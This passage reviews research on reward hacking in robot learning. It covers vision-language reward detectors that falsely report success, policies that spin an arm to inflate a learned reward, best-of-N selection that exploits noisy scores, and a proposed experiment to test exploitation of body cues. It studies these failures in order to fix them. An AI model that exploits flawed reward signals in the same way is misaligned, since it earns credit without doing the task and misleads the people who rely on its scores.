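In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to pick up a nut (a ring with a handle) and fit it over a peg. The reward came from an off-the-shelf vision-language model that judged from video whether the robot had succeeded. The reward climbed during training, while the true success rate stayed at zero in an experiment with five random seeds.

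The model often falsely detected success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. Lifting the nut changes the task state, so this error isn't a response to the robot's body. As in the toy case where success is out of reach, the robot could earn reward for an earlier stage without reaching the last one.

The researchers' repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the model alone and rewrites its instruction. They take a few successful demonstrations and cut each one off at every possible frame. Clips that end before the task is complete should get "no", and the rest should get "yes". A second model reads the mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores higher on

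(share of true "no" answers) + 0.01 × (share of true "yes" answers).

The first term is the fraction of unfinished clips the detector rejects, and the second is the fraction of finished clips it accepts. The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority.

On a task where the robot puts a can in its place, the false positive rate on these clips fell from 26.1% to zero, while the true positive rate fell from 100% to 68.8%. The formula's score still improved, from 0.749 to 1.007. But a detector that always answers "no" would score 1.000, and the robot would learn nothing from it. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovered after reaching an instruction that produced such a detector, so they ran several searches and kept the best result.

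Policies trained with the rewritten instructions succeeded more often than those trained with the originals, by up to 40% on one simulated benchmark. A real Franka arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a handwritten success test. The repair therefore improved training as well as the detector's performance on recordings.

The detector's accuracy on the demonstrations is less informative, because the search used the same clips. The clips that should get "no" also came from successful demonstrations, so none of them showed a failed attempt that ended in the demonstrator's pose. The detector might still wrongly answer "yes" when the arm reaches the right place without the can.

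The rewritten instructions may not suit another robot either. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because of how the stick looked next to the gripper. The wrong colour made the detector more accurate for that robot, but a different gripper could remove the visual effect, and the instruction could then mislead the detector. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if visual conditions change after the demonstrations.

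### Rewards outside their training data

The problem predates vision-language rewards. In 2022, Tien and colleagues traced some of their robots' failures to reward inputs that described the robot's body. In their reaching task, the true reward depended on the distance between the arm's tip and the target, with a small penalty for large actions. The learned reward also took the arm's joint angles and speeds as inputs, though these did not directly determine success.

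Removing features of the robot's own body from the reward model's input made the trained policies perform much better. Performance fell almost linearly as more of these features were left in. The learned reward increased with the speed of one joint, and the policy trained on it spun the arm, which greatly increased that speed and therefore the reward.

Tien and colleagues also measured how far the trained policy's states and actions had moved from the reward's training data, and found a much larger distance when the irrelevant features were present. This explains why accuracy on held-out recordings was a poor predictor of policy failure. Few arms in the recordings spun at full speed, so errors in rewarding that motion had almost no effect on the test, but once training had found the motion, the policy spent most of its time doing it. Some reward models with over 99% accuracy still failed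 to produce good policies.

The training data and the policy's training used the same robot, and the reward model received numbers instead of images. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit the state of the robot's joints, but not that a reward learned from other bodies makes this more likely.

Searching harder can also exploit random errors. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed policy that proposes N short sequences of actions at a time. A simulator predicts what each sequence would do, a scoring rule rates the predictions, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest rating. The policy never trains on these scores, so the experiment tests only the effect of selection.

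Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to select a sequence whose score is too high by chance. If 5 sequences are equally useless and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.12 too high on average. With 75 sequences, it will be about 0.24 too high.

Khattar and colleagues added random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. In a task with a frying pan, raising N from 5 to 75 increased the average predicted reward of the chosen action from 0.119 to 0.196. When the same actions were scored with accurate predictions, their reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task with the added errors, whereas with accurate predictions its success rate reached 100%.

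Another of their tests is closer to a change of body. They made the simulated arm respond more strongly to commands than the real one in the experiment, so the scoring rule rated the actions as if a different arm would carry them out. On one group of tasks near simulated human hands, the share of attempts that finished safely fell from 82% to 70% as N rose from 30 to 75.

The researchers picked these cases, which are among the worst, to show the effect. An imperfect score can fail badly on particular tasks and still be useful on average. Over all 60 cases and three kinds of error, safe completion rose from 43.8% with one sequence to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for accurate predictions.

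### Is there direct evidence for the whole chain?

To show directly that leaked body cues lead to exploitation on a new robot, a study would have to learn a reward from some bodies, use it to train a robot with a different body, and show that this robot raises its reward through a particular body cue without a matching rise in success. None of the studies described here does all of this, so the claim is an inference from separate pieces of evidence.

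| Experiment | New robot? | Isolates a body cue? | Trains a policy on the reward? | High reward without success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Żołna and colleagues, gripper colour | Only the colour is new | Yes | Yes | No, the robot stops improving |
| Hu and colleagues, pixel cost | Yes | Yes, by masking the robot | No, it uses a planner | Apparently |
| Tien and colleagues, joint features | No | Yes, as a group of features | Yes | Yes |
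| Schroeder and colleagues, 40 tasks | In some tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues, wrong drawer | No | No, the cue is an object | Yes | Yes |

Among studies of transfer to a new robot, Hu and colleagues come closest to showing this failure. Their planner pulled an unfamiliar arm back and left the object alone, but its cost function simply compared pixels and was not a reward learned from other bodies. Among studies of training, Tien and colleagues come closest, but their robot's body never changed.

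The arm that learned to line up its gripper with the camera adds a link for viewpoint, again without a comparison between bodies.

Each step has happened somewhere, so the full sequence is plausible, but that doesn't show how often all the steps happen together. A reward might depend on the arm's pose but still score success higher than failure on the new robot, or the new robot might never find the pose that scores well. Training on many robots could also weaken the reward's dependence on pose before the target robot starts.

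*CRITICHACK* proposes a design for the missing experiment. Researchers would freeze a reward learned from several simulated bodies and train a held-out body on it. They would then repeat the training with the same starting policy and number of attempts, but score images in which the arm always appears in one standard pose. A third set of runs would use the true reward to check that the held-out body can learn the task at all.

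If the first robot gained reward by copying the demonstrators' pose while the second learned the task, the pose would be the cause of the failure. The researchers would also need to train one of the source bodies on the original reward. If that robot also learned to copy the pose, the reward would be exploitable in general, and the change of body would not explain the failure.
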